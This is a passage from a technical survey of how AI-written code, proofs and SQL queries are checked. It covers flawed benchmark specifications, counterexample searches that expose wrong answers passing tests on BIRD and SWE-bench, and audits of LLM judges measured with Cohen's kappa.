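It proved 160 of them and disproved the other 23 with counterexamples. Each disproof means a reference program violates its reference specification on some input, so at least one of the two is wrong. At least two of VERINA's makers had reviewed every task, and the programs and specifications had passed all their tests. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* reports 100% for its own prover in 2026. Since some of the original statements are false, that score must either include disproofs as successes or be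 for a corrected version of the benchmark.

If a model fails to find a proof, the worst result is that a correct program goes unverified. But Lean accepts a wrong specification as long as it is well formed. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write specifications for VERINA using four different methods, and Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of them as well formed, but that check doesn't test what they mean.

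### Half of CLEVER's references were wrong

CLEVER's specifications were handwritten, and each took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) ran three AI agents on the benchmark and used their objections to audit it. The audit identified 80 of the 161 reference specifications as flawed, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

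Nair and colleagues describe one flaw in detail. The task is to compute a triangle's area *r* from its base *a* and height *h*. Without the Lean notation, the intended and actual specifications are

$$\text{intended: } (a=0\rightarrow r=0)\wedge(a\neq0\rightarrow 2r/a=h)$$

$$\text{actual: } a=0\rightarrow\big(r=0\wedge(a\neq0\rightarrow 2r/a=h)\big)$$

The actual version restricts the output only when *a* is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the area is 3, but an output of 999 also satisfies the specification. A missing pair of brackets causes the error, and Sosso and colleagues found 12 specifications with errors of this type. In another 15, the writer had joined two conditions with "and" instead of "if … then". "The input is valid and the output is right" is false whenever the input is invalid, so no program can satisfy it on all inputs.

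A reference specification that is too strict causes false rejects, and one that is too weak can cause false accepts. The three agents proved programs correct against flawed references in 34, 33 and 24 cases, more often when the flaw weakened the specification. Some of those programs may be correct, but these proofs don't establish that. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Comparing each reference with a specification an agent had written independently exposed most of them, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy but hard to prove equivalent to a strong one.

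Partly wrong references also distort the scores for writing specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 produced what the audit counted as a valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. The count of 159 is based on the model's own judgement, which the auditors inspected. For 13 tasks, the model's specification and the reference were different but defensible interpretations of the description, as with the Behcet queries. Most of these differences concerned inputs at the edge of what the task allows.

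A specification's equivalence to a reference can even be vacuous. CLEVER's theorem requires that exactly the same programs satisfy the specification and the reference, so it is also true when no program can satisfy either. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

Translating a mathematical theorem into Lean carries the same risk, since the kernel checks the proof of the formal statement but not whether that statement matches the informal one. Nair and colleagues applied two measures used for such translations to program specifications. One scores the structural similarity of two statements from 0 to 1, and the other searches for a proof that they are equivalent. For a task that adds two integers, the model's specification required the result to equal *x* + *y*, while the reference required result − *x* − *y* to equal 0. These mean the same, but the similarity score was 0.2 and the proof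 search failed. The triangle specification, which does differ in meaning from its reference, also scored 0.2. In both cases the tool had reduced the statements to fragments before comparing them, so the score reflected little of their meaning.

### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested on outputs already known to be right or wrong, before anyone writes a program for it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes two checks. The specification should accept every known right output and reject wrong outputs made by altering right ones. In the sorting table, all four versions of the specification pass the first check. On the second, they reject one, two, three and four of the four wrong outputs, respectively. Lahiri calls the first property soundness and the second completeness, while Ye and colleagues swap the two terms.

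The second check depends on the choice of wrong outputs. If the table had no row for 1, 3, 3, the third version would have a perfect score. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and models make. Li and colleagues altered working programs instead of single outputs, ran the altered programs on the original test inputs, and found that their specifications rejected 98.6% of them. They also required each specification to accept every output of the original program. This method catches many weak specifications, but if the original program has a bug, the specification has to allow it.

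Such checks can find errors that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements common to two lists, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. The empty list always satisfies both conditions, even when the two lists share elements. With "if and only if", the specification would also have required every shared element to appear in the result. Lahiri reports that, across the whole set of specifications, automated checks found three wrong labels and two specifications with copy-and-paste errors, all of which the reviewers had overlooked.

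Testing a specification's postcondition does not check its precondition. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle, so any program would satisfy the specification on those inputs. They recommend a third score, the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts. Their experiments do not measure how often models make this mistake.

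Specifications can be difficult to test because they may contain "for every" or "there exists" conditions that the computer has no way to evaluate. One generated specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, scored zero on every test for this reason, although it clearly excludes the wrong output 2, 2, 5. Nair and colleagues' test program recorded 469 VERINA results as failures, but 357 of them came with explicit tool errors and the other 112 lacked the evidence to confirm a real fault. These results were inconclusive, so scoring them as wrong specifications would have been badly misleading.

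### Asking the person who made the request

All these tests need someone to decide which outputs are right. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), by Madeline Endres, Lahiri and colleagues, discusses a request to remove duplicates from a list. For 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2, or 1, 3, 4, which drops it altogether. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, and a programmer could recognise the second as the intended one:

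```
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

This settles the ambiguity, but the specification is still incomplete because an empty list satisfies it, just as an empty list satisfies "the output is in order". Lahiri's 2026 version adds that every number occurring once in the input must appear in the result. The list 1, 1, 3, 4 still passes, even though it contains a duplicate.

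A partial postcondition can still help find bugs, because a program that violates a correct postcondition is wrong, however much the postcondition leaves out. Language models wrote postconditions from descriptions for Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, and these postconditions caught one bug in eight.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Each answer eliminates the candidates that contradict it. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. A misreading that all the candidates share goes unnoticed, as with paired SQL translations.

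### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Long before language models wrote proofs, specialists had verified some substantial systems by hand. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers work together over a network, following a protocol meant to keep their data consistent. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

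The team spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs and found none. Faria (2017) quotes the relevant passage in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. The bugs the team did find were in parts that the proofs had assumed worked: the specifications, the verification tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

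*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a client that gets no reply and sends its request again. If the specification doesn't require the system to carry out the request at most once, the system could make the same payment twice and the proof would still be valid. Likewise, a proof that an agent's program sends the right message doesn't show that the mail server delivers it.

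Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs with the many known in unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, replying on the same mailing list, objects that the fair comparison is with systems whose developers spent the same resources on other methods. That objection concerns whether proofs are worth the resources they take, which have since fallen sharply for small programs, and does not weaken the finding about where the bugs were. The MIT notes mention testing the specification and fuzzing the interfaces, that is, feeding large amounts of random input to the points where verified and unverified code meet.

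## Counterexample searches: wrong answers that pass their tests

Agents rarely submit a proof with their answers, so most graders run tests, and tests cover only the inputs someone chose. Several research groups have measured how many wrong answers pass by taking answers that a benchmark's tests accepted and searching for an input on which each answer behaves differently from its reference answer. Anyone can confirm a difference by running both on that input. If the reference matches the intent, the pass was a false accept. But the reference may be wrong, or the person asking may not care about the difference, so researchers in the more careful studies also inspect a sample of the differences by hand.

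Some studies report the share of accepted answers that differ from the reference, and others report how far the score falls. The two are related by

$$\text{fall in score}=\text{share of answers accepted}\times\text{share of accepted answers that differ}$$

If a system passes 70% of its tasks and a search finds differences in a fifth of the accepted answers, the score falls by 14 percentage points.

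### Databases built to expose mistakes

For text-to-SQL, the earliest remedy was to test on more databases. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) proposed *test-suite accuracy*, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the gold query on every database in a small collection. To build the collection, a program makes slightly altered copies of the gold query, for instance by replacing "more than" with "at least" or dropping a condition. It then fills many databases with random values and keeps a few that, between them, make the altered copies return something different from the gold query.

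Suppose the gold query selects people who earn more than 50,000, one altered copy changes "more than" to "at least", and another drops the condition. The first copy gives a different result from the gold query on a database with someone earning exactly 50,000, and the second does so on a database with someone earning 30,000. Because this collection of databases depends only on the gold query, it can grade every system, but it can also miss a mistake that resembles none of the altered copies.

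ParSEval, a tool by Chen, Miao and colleagues, generates databases based on each query's plan, the series of filters, joins and other steps by which a database system computes a result. It tries to create rows that exercise those steps. Developers can choose which integrity rules the data must obey and whether duplicates count. When two queries return different results on a database, the tool displays that database.

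Random values are unreliable when a counterexample needs several rows that fit together in a particular way. SpotIt, the system that found the returning Behcet patient, instead uses a solver to search for the values.

### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. They ran the bounded checker on every query that had passed BIRD's test, with a limit of five rows per table and ten minutes of computing time. The checker usually found a counterexample within seconds. The team then ran the counterexamples in SQLite, a real database system, and discarded those on which the two queries returned the same result. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples held up.

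In a second round, which they call cross-checking, they used the counterexamples found for one system's query to test the other nine systems' answers to the same question. The table gives each system's accuracy in percent. The last column gives its rank on each of the three measures, in order.

| System | BIRD's test | SpotIt | SpotIt with cross-checking | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL + XiYanSQL | 71.32 | 58.80 | 57.82 | 1, 3, 4 |
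| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 59.84 | 59.13 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 55.87 | 55.02 | 3, 6, 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 59.45 | 59.00 | 4, 2, 2 |
| CSC-SQL + Qwen 7B | 69.17 | 58.54 | 57.95 | 5, 4, 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67 | 56.58 | 55.80 | 6, 5, 5 |
| OmniSQL | 66.88 | 54.69 | 54.04 | 7, 7, 7 |
| GSR | 66.49 | 54.56 | 53.72 | 8, 8, 8 |
| CHESS | 63.62 | 52.87 | 52.35 | 9, 9, 9 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43 | 51.37 | 50.98 | 10, 10, 10 |

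SpotIt lowers accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 points, and cross-checking lowers it by up to one more point. This means 14% to 19% of each system's accepted queries differ from the gold query. The leader on BIRD's test falls to third place, or fourth with cross-checking, and Alpha-SQL falls from third to sixth. The bottom four keep their places.

These figures probably undercount the differences. The checker could not translate 3% to 6% of the accepted queries. Those queries kept their passes, as did any whose check ran out of time. The limit of five rows also hides some differences. Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the limit from one row to seven for the top system and found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but few more beyond three. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) objects that failing to find a counterexample does not prove two queries equivalent, yet SpotIt reports the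 share of queries that survive the search as a system's accuracy. The objection is fair for queries with large thresholds, such as the earlier one for airlines with more than 1,000 flights. Still, most differences that the solver can find seem to need very little data. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) relies on this to train a model with the same kind of check, using only two rows per table and 30 seconds per query.

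The checker's limits matter more on the 135 SQLite questions in Spider 2.0. OmniSQL's accuracy fell from 34.1% to 22.2% and GPT-5's from 42.2% to 36.3%. But the checker could handle only 61% of OmniSQL's accepted queries and 51% of GPT-5's, mainly because many of the others use window functions. GPT-5's accuracy fell less partly because a larger share of its accepted queries could not be checked.

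### Which query was at fault

Some of the differences are plainly mistakes by the text-to-SQL system. One BIRD request is for the college of the person named Katy who is linked to a particular major. The generated query selects everyone named Katy, without filtering by major. It passes on the test database, but it would return an extra college if there were a second Katy with another major.

In other cases the gold query is wrong. One annotator had to find which country's petrol station had the first paying customer on a certain day, but sorted the transactions from latest to earliest and took the top one, which gives the last customer. The generated query correctly sorts them from earliest to latest. A third group of requests has no single right answer. For example, a request for the comment with the highest score does not specify how to handle ties.

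Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 differences for the system that led BIRD's ranking. They blamed the generated query in 13 cases and an ambiguous request in 5, which leaves about 32 with a faulty gold query. If the sample is representative, about 50 of the system's 192 differences are its own mistakes, and correcting for them would lower its accuracy by about 3 points instead of 12.5. With a sample this small, any drop from 2 to 5 points is plausible. The true drop may also be higher because the inspectors recorded only the main cause of each difference, and a generated query can be wrong even when the gold query is too.

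On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test, but cross-checking showed that every one of their queries could return a different result from the gold query. The gold query was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems made real errors in only 2. The systems seldom shared a misreading on these questions, even though they all rely on language models trained on similar text. When many systems agree with each other and disagree with the reference, an auditor should check the reference first.

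A difference from the reference query's results is much stronger evidence of an error when the reference is correct by definition. If a company asks a model to make an existing query faster, the old query defines what the new one must return. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which about a third of more than 3,100 such rewrites returned different results from the original query. In text-to-SQL, an annotator writes the reference query, which may itself be wrong.

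### Counterexamples that could occur in practice

A solver left to itself produces strange databases, with a district called "2147483648" or a football team whose speed rating is −2. A developer may reasonably doubt whether a query that fails only on such data is wrong. In a 2026 follow-up with Andrew Tremante as first author, Klopfenstein and colleagues therefore restricted the search to more realistic data. (They call the new tool SpotIt+, a name that the original paper used for cross-checking.)

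The tool first looks for patterns in BIRD's test databases. It records the range of each numeric column, the values in each column that has at most 30 different ones, and which columns have no missing values. It also records pairs of columns in which one value determines the other or is never larger than the other. This gave 6,264 candidate constraints for the eleven databases. A language model, GPT-5.1, then judged whether each constraint would hold beyond the test data and kept 1,916. It could also widen a range, so if all the patients in the data are between 30 and 60 years old, it might allow ages from 0 to 120.

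With these constraints, the ten systems' accuracy is 6.1 to 8.8 points lower than on BIRD's test. In a fresh run without them, it was 8.7 to 12.5 points lower. Realistic data therefore reduces each system's drop by between a quarter and a third. The rankings also change less, since the leader on BIRD's test now falls only to second place.

The constraints remove one difference between two queries for a football team's average speed rating. The generated query uses AVG, which skips missing ratings, while the gold query divides the sum of the ratings by the number of rows, including rows with no rating. The two disagree only if a rating is missing, and none is missing in the data, so the model accepted a rule that none ever will be. Two queries for the most common nationality among racing drivers also disagree only when a value is missing. Every driver in the data has a nationality, but the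 model rejected the rule that every driver always will, so the difference still counts. Both judgements are defensible, but they rest on a language model's guess about future data.

Constraints copied from the data can hide mistakes. A BIRD request asks about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The gold query uses BETWEEN, which wrongly includes 8000, and the generated query excludes it. The lowest income in the test data is 8110, so a constraint requiring incomes of at least 8110 would rule out every counterexample. GPT-5.1 relaxed the range, and the solver then found a counterexample, a district with an income of exactly 8000. Across the whole benchmark, however, the model's review made little difference, as accuracy was at most 0.7 points higher with unreviewed constraints.

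### Queries checked against a business definition

Companies often change how they define a figure. Suppose a shop makes a sale of 100 in January and refunds 20 of it in February. January's sales are 100 if a refund counts in the month the shop pays it, but 80 if it counts in the month of the original sale. If the database contains no refunds, a query written for either definition returns a January figure that is correct under both.

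In October 2026, Zhu, Chen and colleagues studied such cases in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*. They wrote 32 pairs of old and new definitions. In 26 pairs the meaning changed, for example in how refunds or tax were treated or which date set an exchange rate. The other six changed only documentation or an unrelated figure. Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 12B, each wrote a query for every definition. Zhu and colleagues checked the old query against both definitions and the new query against the new definition, for a total of 192 cases.

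The reference here is the definition itself, which a separate program evaluates directly. To label each case, the team compared the query with the definition on 381 small artificial ledgers of sales, payments, refunds and exchange rates. The ledgers had to obey business rules, such as that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. The query disagreed with the definition on at least one ledger in 144 cases and agreed on all 381 in 36 cases. Another 12 cases remained unresolved.

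Of the 144 nonconforming cases, 63 gave the right answer on the current data. A grader that ran the query once on that data would have accepted all 63. Eight well-chosen ledgers, one of them the current data, exposed 137 of the 144:

| Check | Wrong queries exposed, of 144 |
|---|---|
| Current data only | 81 |
| Two ledgers in an arbitrary order | 99 |
| Two ledgers chosen to cover likely misreadings | 118 |
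| Eight ledgers in an arbitrary order | 127 |
| Eight ledgers chosen to cover likely misreadings | 137 |
| All 81 ledgers available to the checks | 140 |

The chosen ledgers include cases such as a refund that crosses the end of a month, or an exchange rate that changes between a sale and its refund. Choosing ledgers to test the latest change in the definition worked no better than choosing them to cover the whole current definition. The most useful information was a list of the ways a query could get the definition wrong.

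No check rejected any of the 36 agreeing queries. This was certain in advance, because a query that agrees on all 381 ledgers also agrees on any eight of them. The property is still useful in a grader, because every rejection comes with a ledger that anyone can inspect.

The most common mistake in an earlier pilot came from how SQL handles NULL, not from changed definitions. Many queries totaled sales and refunds separately, then subtracted refunds from sales. If there are no refunds, SQL returns NULL for their total, and sales minus NULL is NULL. An outer function then turned the NULL into zero, so a month with sales but no refunds appeared to have no sales. The error doesn't show up when the current data contains a refund.

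The models were small, the team wrote all the definitions and the schema, and most of the queries were wrong, so the study does not indicate how often stronger models make such mistakes. It does illustrate how much the choice of test data matters and how hard it is to apply general tools to business data. Zhu and colleagues tried ParSEval on eight of their queries, allowing two seconds for each. It settled none of them because the databases it generated contained malformed dates or dates in an unsupported format.

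### From short functions to SWE-bench patches

EvalPlus (2023) was an early large-scale use of the design on code. It extended the tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems, with inputs generated by a language model and automatic alterations of existing inputs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at 80 times the original number of tests. The approach suits short functions because a new input may be just another number or list, and running the reference solution on it gives the expected output.

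A SWE-bench patch changes part of a large program, and an input may be a series of calls that sets up files, settings and objects. The first studies of wrong patches therefore relied on people to read them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises a study of 251 patches by SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running GPT-4. The study found that 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed the tests.

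Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) automated the search in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. They took the 877 patches by three agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmer changed along with the fix. Before generating any new tests, Wang and colleagues ran all of the project's existing tests and found that 7.8% of the accepted patches broke something that the reference patch did not.

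Their tool, PatchDiff, then looks for further differences. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that the patches changed. For up to ten of these functions, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each proposed test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

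PatchDiff found a difference from the reference patch in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Generating tests that target the difference seems essential. On 133 patches that two general-purpose test generators could also process in principle, PatchDiff distinguished 56 from the reference, while the other tools distinguished none, often because they failed to produce a working test.

### How many of the different patches were wrong

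Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, a mathematics library. Creating a point in the plane with automatic simplification switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real numbers. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off, which removes the false error but also allows points with imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches, including this one, fix the reported problem but break something else. Another six fix the problem only for some inputs.

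A typical undecidable case comes from the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when users saved certain figures to a file for later use. Each figure was linked to a canvas, the object that draws it on screen, and the program could not save that object. The agent's patch drops the canvas, so the reloaded figure has none. The reference patch keeps the canvas accessible after reloading. The only requirement in the issue is that saving should work, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

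From the 22 wrong patches, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by a little over six points on average. The estimate includes some patches that failed the project's other tests even though PatchDiff found no difference. It excludes the 51 undecided patches. If all of those were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. The evidence is therefore consistent with any rate between about 11% and 31%, before allowing for the small sample. Most of that range is due to issues that do not specify the behaviour in question.

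Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the reference because they made an extra change, such as handling another kind of input, and only 4 because they left a change out. Most of the rest made the same change in a different way or took a different approach to the problem. Extra changes may be harmless or even improvements, but they caused 8 of the 22 errors that were certain.

### Stronger tests for newer agents

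The agents in that study date from 2024. For *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 agents that led the SWE-bench Verified ranking at the end of 2025, and built stronger tests for each task. A language model first writes tests that run the parts of the program connected to the fix. It then writes *mutants*, plausible altered versions of the reference patch that contain a deliberate mistake but pass the tests, and adds tests that catch them. These mutants resemble the altered gold queries in a distilled test suite. The first generated tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not yet run raised this only to 198, while adding tests based on the mutants raised it to 251.

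The final tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the harder benchmark did not have better tests.

Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as incorrect, but their evidence is weaker than Wang and colleagues' inspection. In one example, 25 patches fail because they pass on a database password unchanged, while the reference first converts it to text. The difference appears only if someone has entered the password as a number, a case that Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. They had no category for patches that might be correct, so the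 sorting cannot show how many were.

Yu and colleagues did check the new tests. On 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests demanded details found only in the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and the team rewrote or removed them. They call 53 in 500 a false-reject rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject, which remains unknown. Leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, so they account for 23% of all rejections, though they make up only 11% of the benchmark. These tasks may be harder, or some of their tests may still be too specific after the repair.

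A newer model's accepted patches differ from the reference at a similar rate. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 tasks, and its patches passed the tests on 85.0% of them. A language model then wrote new tests to separate each accepted patch from the reference, and patches for only 58.2% of the tasks survived. By the formula above, the search overturned 134 of 425 accepted patches, or 31.5%. The paper describes the gap as 26.8% of the accepted patches, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 tasks.

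| Study | Accepted patches | Differed from the reference or failed new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, by three agents | 29.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, by 30 agents | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425, by Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% |

The table does not show whether patches have become more or less reliable, because the three searches differ and a better search finds more differences in the same patches. Yu and colleagues also tried to exclude harmless differences, whereas Ma and colleagues counted any test that the reference passes and the agent's patch fails.

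### A specification in place of a reference patch

Unlike a reference patch, a formal specification can leave open the details of a program's behaviour that don't matter. Ma and colleagues therefore had language models write a specification for each of the 500 tasks, with access to the reference patch and the hidden tests, and then try to find errors in it. In one task, a plotting program cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires the edges of the plotted area to enclose every point and each edge to touch at least one of them. Any patch that meets both conditions is acceptable, however it works.

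With these specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 94% to 96% of the tasks, depending on the verification language, and on 94% to 95% it also proved its solution correct. Almost no patch that passed the tests failed the proof. Ma and colleagues conclude that formal specifications close the gap that tests leave open. These results are not quite comparable with the earlier fall from 85.0% to 58.2%, because the earlier patches had to match the reference on every input that the search tried, while these had to satisfy a specification that may leave some behaviour open. The proofs also apply to a translation of the Python patch into a language that a prover can handle, and a panel of language models judges whether the translation matches the original.

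When Opus 4.8 wrote its own specification, it passed the tests on 84% to 86% of tasks, about as often as without one. When Ma and colleagues had the model write specifications from the issue and the code alone, only 56% passed their audit. Few of the specifications rejected valid inputs or accepted wrong programs for the functions they covered. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was omitting some of the behaviour that the issue required. A patch can satisfy such a specification and still get the missing part wrong.

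### Rejected answers and shared mistakes

All these searches start from accepted answers, so they cannot find false rejects. When a query fails, the test database is already a counterexample, so there is nothing left to search for. But many of these queries may have failed because the gold query is wrong. The system that led BIRD's ranking failed the official test on 439 questions, and at least eight of the other nine systems also failed on 294 of these. Klopfenstein and colleagues suspect that many of the 294 gold queries are wrong, as they were on most of the 36 questions where every system differed from the gold query. If so, even a perfect system could not score much above 80% on the official test. Someone would have to read the questions and the gold queries to confirm this.

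A search also cannot find a mistake that the answer shares with its reference, like the one in both Behcet queries. The same is true of patches. PatchDiff skips any patch that is identical to the reference apart from comments, which was the case for 15 of the 133 patches in its comparison with other tools. If the original programmer made a mistake in one of those fixes, the agent's copy contains it too, and every test that compares the two will pass.

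## Judge experiments: language models grading queries and code

An LLM judge can read the request, so it might catch a mistake that an answer shares with its reference.

Developers give judges different inputs. Zeng and colleagues' prompt contains two queries to compare and can also include the schema, the queries' results and worked examples. The judge in the production system that Liu and colleagues audited gets the schema, the request, the generated query and the first ten rows of its result, but no reference query. Judges of code often get only a task description and a function, without tests.

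### Scoring a judge

Researchers compare a judge's verdicts with labels from people or from tests. The share of matching verdicts can mislead, because a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time if 90% of the queries are right. Many studies therefore report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people gave their verdicts independently, each at the same rates as observed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

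Suppose people label 80 of 100 queries right and 20 wrong. The judge accepts 74 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the people on 74 + 14 = 88 queries. It accepts 80 queries in all, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If only 5 of the 100 queries were wrong and the judge made errors at the same rates, its agreement would rise to about 91% but its kappa would fall to about 0.41. Error rates are easier to compare between studies. In the figures below, the false-reject rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejected, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepted.

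### An audit of a judge in production

Liu and colleagues' system produces test questions for a company's text-to-SQL tools. The database is one table of 604,146 artificial customers, modelled on a telecom company's records. One language model invents questions and three others write queries for them. If at least two of the queries return the same rows, or a debate between models resolves the disagreement, the query goes to the judge, which was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The audit began after analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting plausible queries for reasons that proved unsound when checked.

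Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of them from the judge's rejections:

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 44 | 6 |
| Judge rejects | 148 | 36 |

The judge agreed with the two researchers' labels on 80 of the 234 queries, and chance alone would give about 74 (kappa = 0.04). It rejected 77.1% of the correct queries and accepted 14.3% of the incorrect ones. An outside annotator who had not seen the labels agreed with the researchers on 95.7% of the queries, so the labels do not just reflect their personal judgment.

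This sample consists largely of disputed cases, so it overstates how often the judge errs in ordinary use. On another 200 questions, which Liu and colleagues describe as a random sample, the judge's kappa was 0.42, still modest for the last check in a pipeline.

About two thirds of the 148 false rejects have the same cause. One column holds an income grade, which can be A, B, C, D, E ("other"), z ("not provided") or missing. When such values appeared among the ten rows, the judge rejected the query for including invalid grades, although the request did not exclude any. The judge rejected other queries because they lacked a LIMIT or special treatment of missing values that nobody had requested. The two-thirds figure is approximate. The second coder was gpt-4o-mini, the model under audit, and it agreed on only 68% of the cases that the researchers had put in this group.

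### Changing the prompt or the model

Liu and colleagues tried four other prompts on the same model and the same 234 queries:

| Prompt | False rejects | False accepts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in production | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Reason step by step | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Definition of an unfaithful query | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| No result rows shown | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Reject only for breaking a stated requirement | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |

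Every new prompt reduced false rejects but increased false accepts. Hiding the result rows eliminated 93 of the 98 false rejects over income grades, but the judge then accepted most of the wrong queries. If a judge gave verdicts at random, its false-reject and false-accept rates would add up to 100%. This judge's rates add up to 91% with the production prompt and 67% with the best prompt, so the new prompts mainly made it more likely to accept and only modestly better at telling right queries from wrong ones.

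Zeng and colleagues found a smaller shift of the same kind in an earlier experiment. They asked GPT-4o to compare 80 pairs of equivalent queries and 80 pairs of non-equivalent ones. They then rewrote nested queries as joins and prompted the model to imagine a small database and work out each query's result on it. False rejects fell from 38.75% to 5%, while false accepts rose from 10% to 16.25%.

Replacing the model helped much more than rewording the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave the production prompt to three newer judges:

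| Judge | Kappa, disputed sample | False rejects, disputed sample | False accepts, disputed sample | Kappa, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.04 | 77.1% | 14.3% | 0.42 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 4.7% | 35.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 3.7% | about 30% | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 1.6% | about 36% | 0.93 |

The false-accept rates for Qwen and Opus can be calculated from their other published scores. Both judges rarely reject correct queries, but on disputed cases they accept about a third of incorrect ones. On the second sample, Qwen made only four errors in 200, all false rejects.

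That second sample may be easier than ordinary use because it apparently lacks the disputed queries from the first. It may also not be random. Qwen rejected exactly 40 of the sample's 200 queries, almost twice the share it rejected in the whole collection, and Liu and colleagues later reweight the sample by verdict. This suggests that they drew a set number of queries for each verdict. Reweighting hardly changes Qwen's kappa.

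Qwen runs on the company's own hardware for about $0.10 per thousand verdicts, compared with $30 for Opus. In 96 cases where the two disagreed, people agreed with Qwen 57 times and with Opus 39 times, too small a difference to show which is better. The company now uses Qwen for routine work.

### The 98% result

*AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports far better agreement with human labels, using an older model, GPT-4o, as the judge. GPT-4o matched the labels on 98.1% of 106 questions about BIRD's financial database and 98.4% of 129 about its football database. It accepted 2 of 34 wrong results in the first set and 2 of 44 in the second, and rejected no correct ones. Kappa works out to about 0.96 for both sets.

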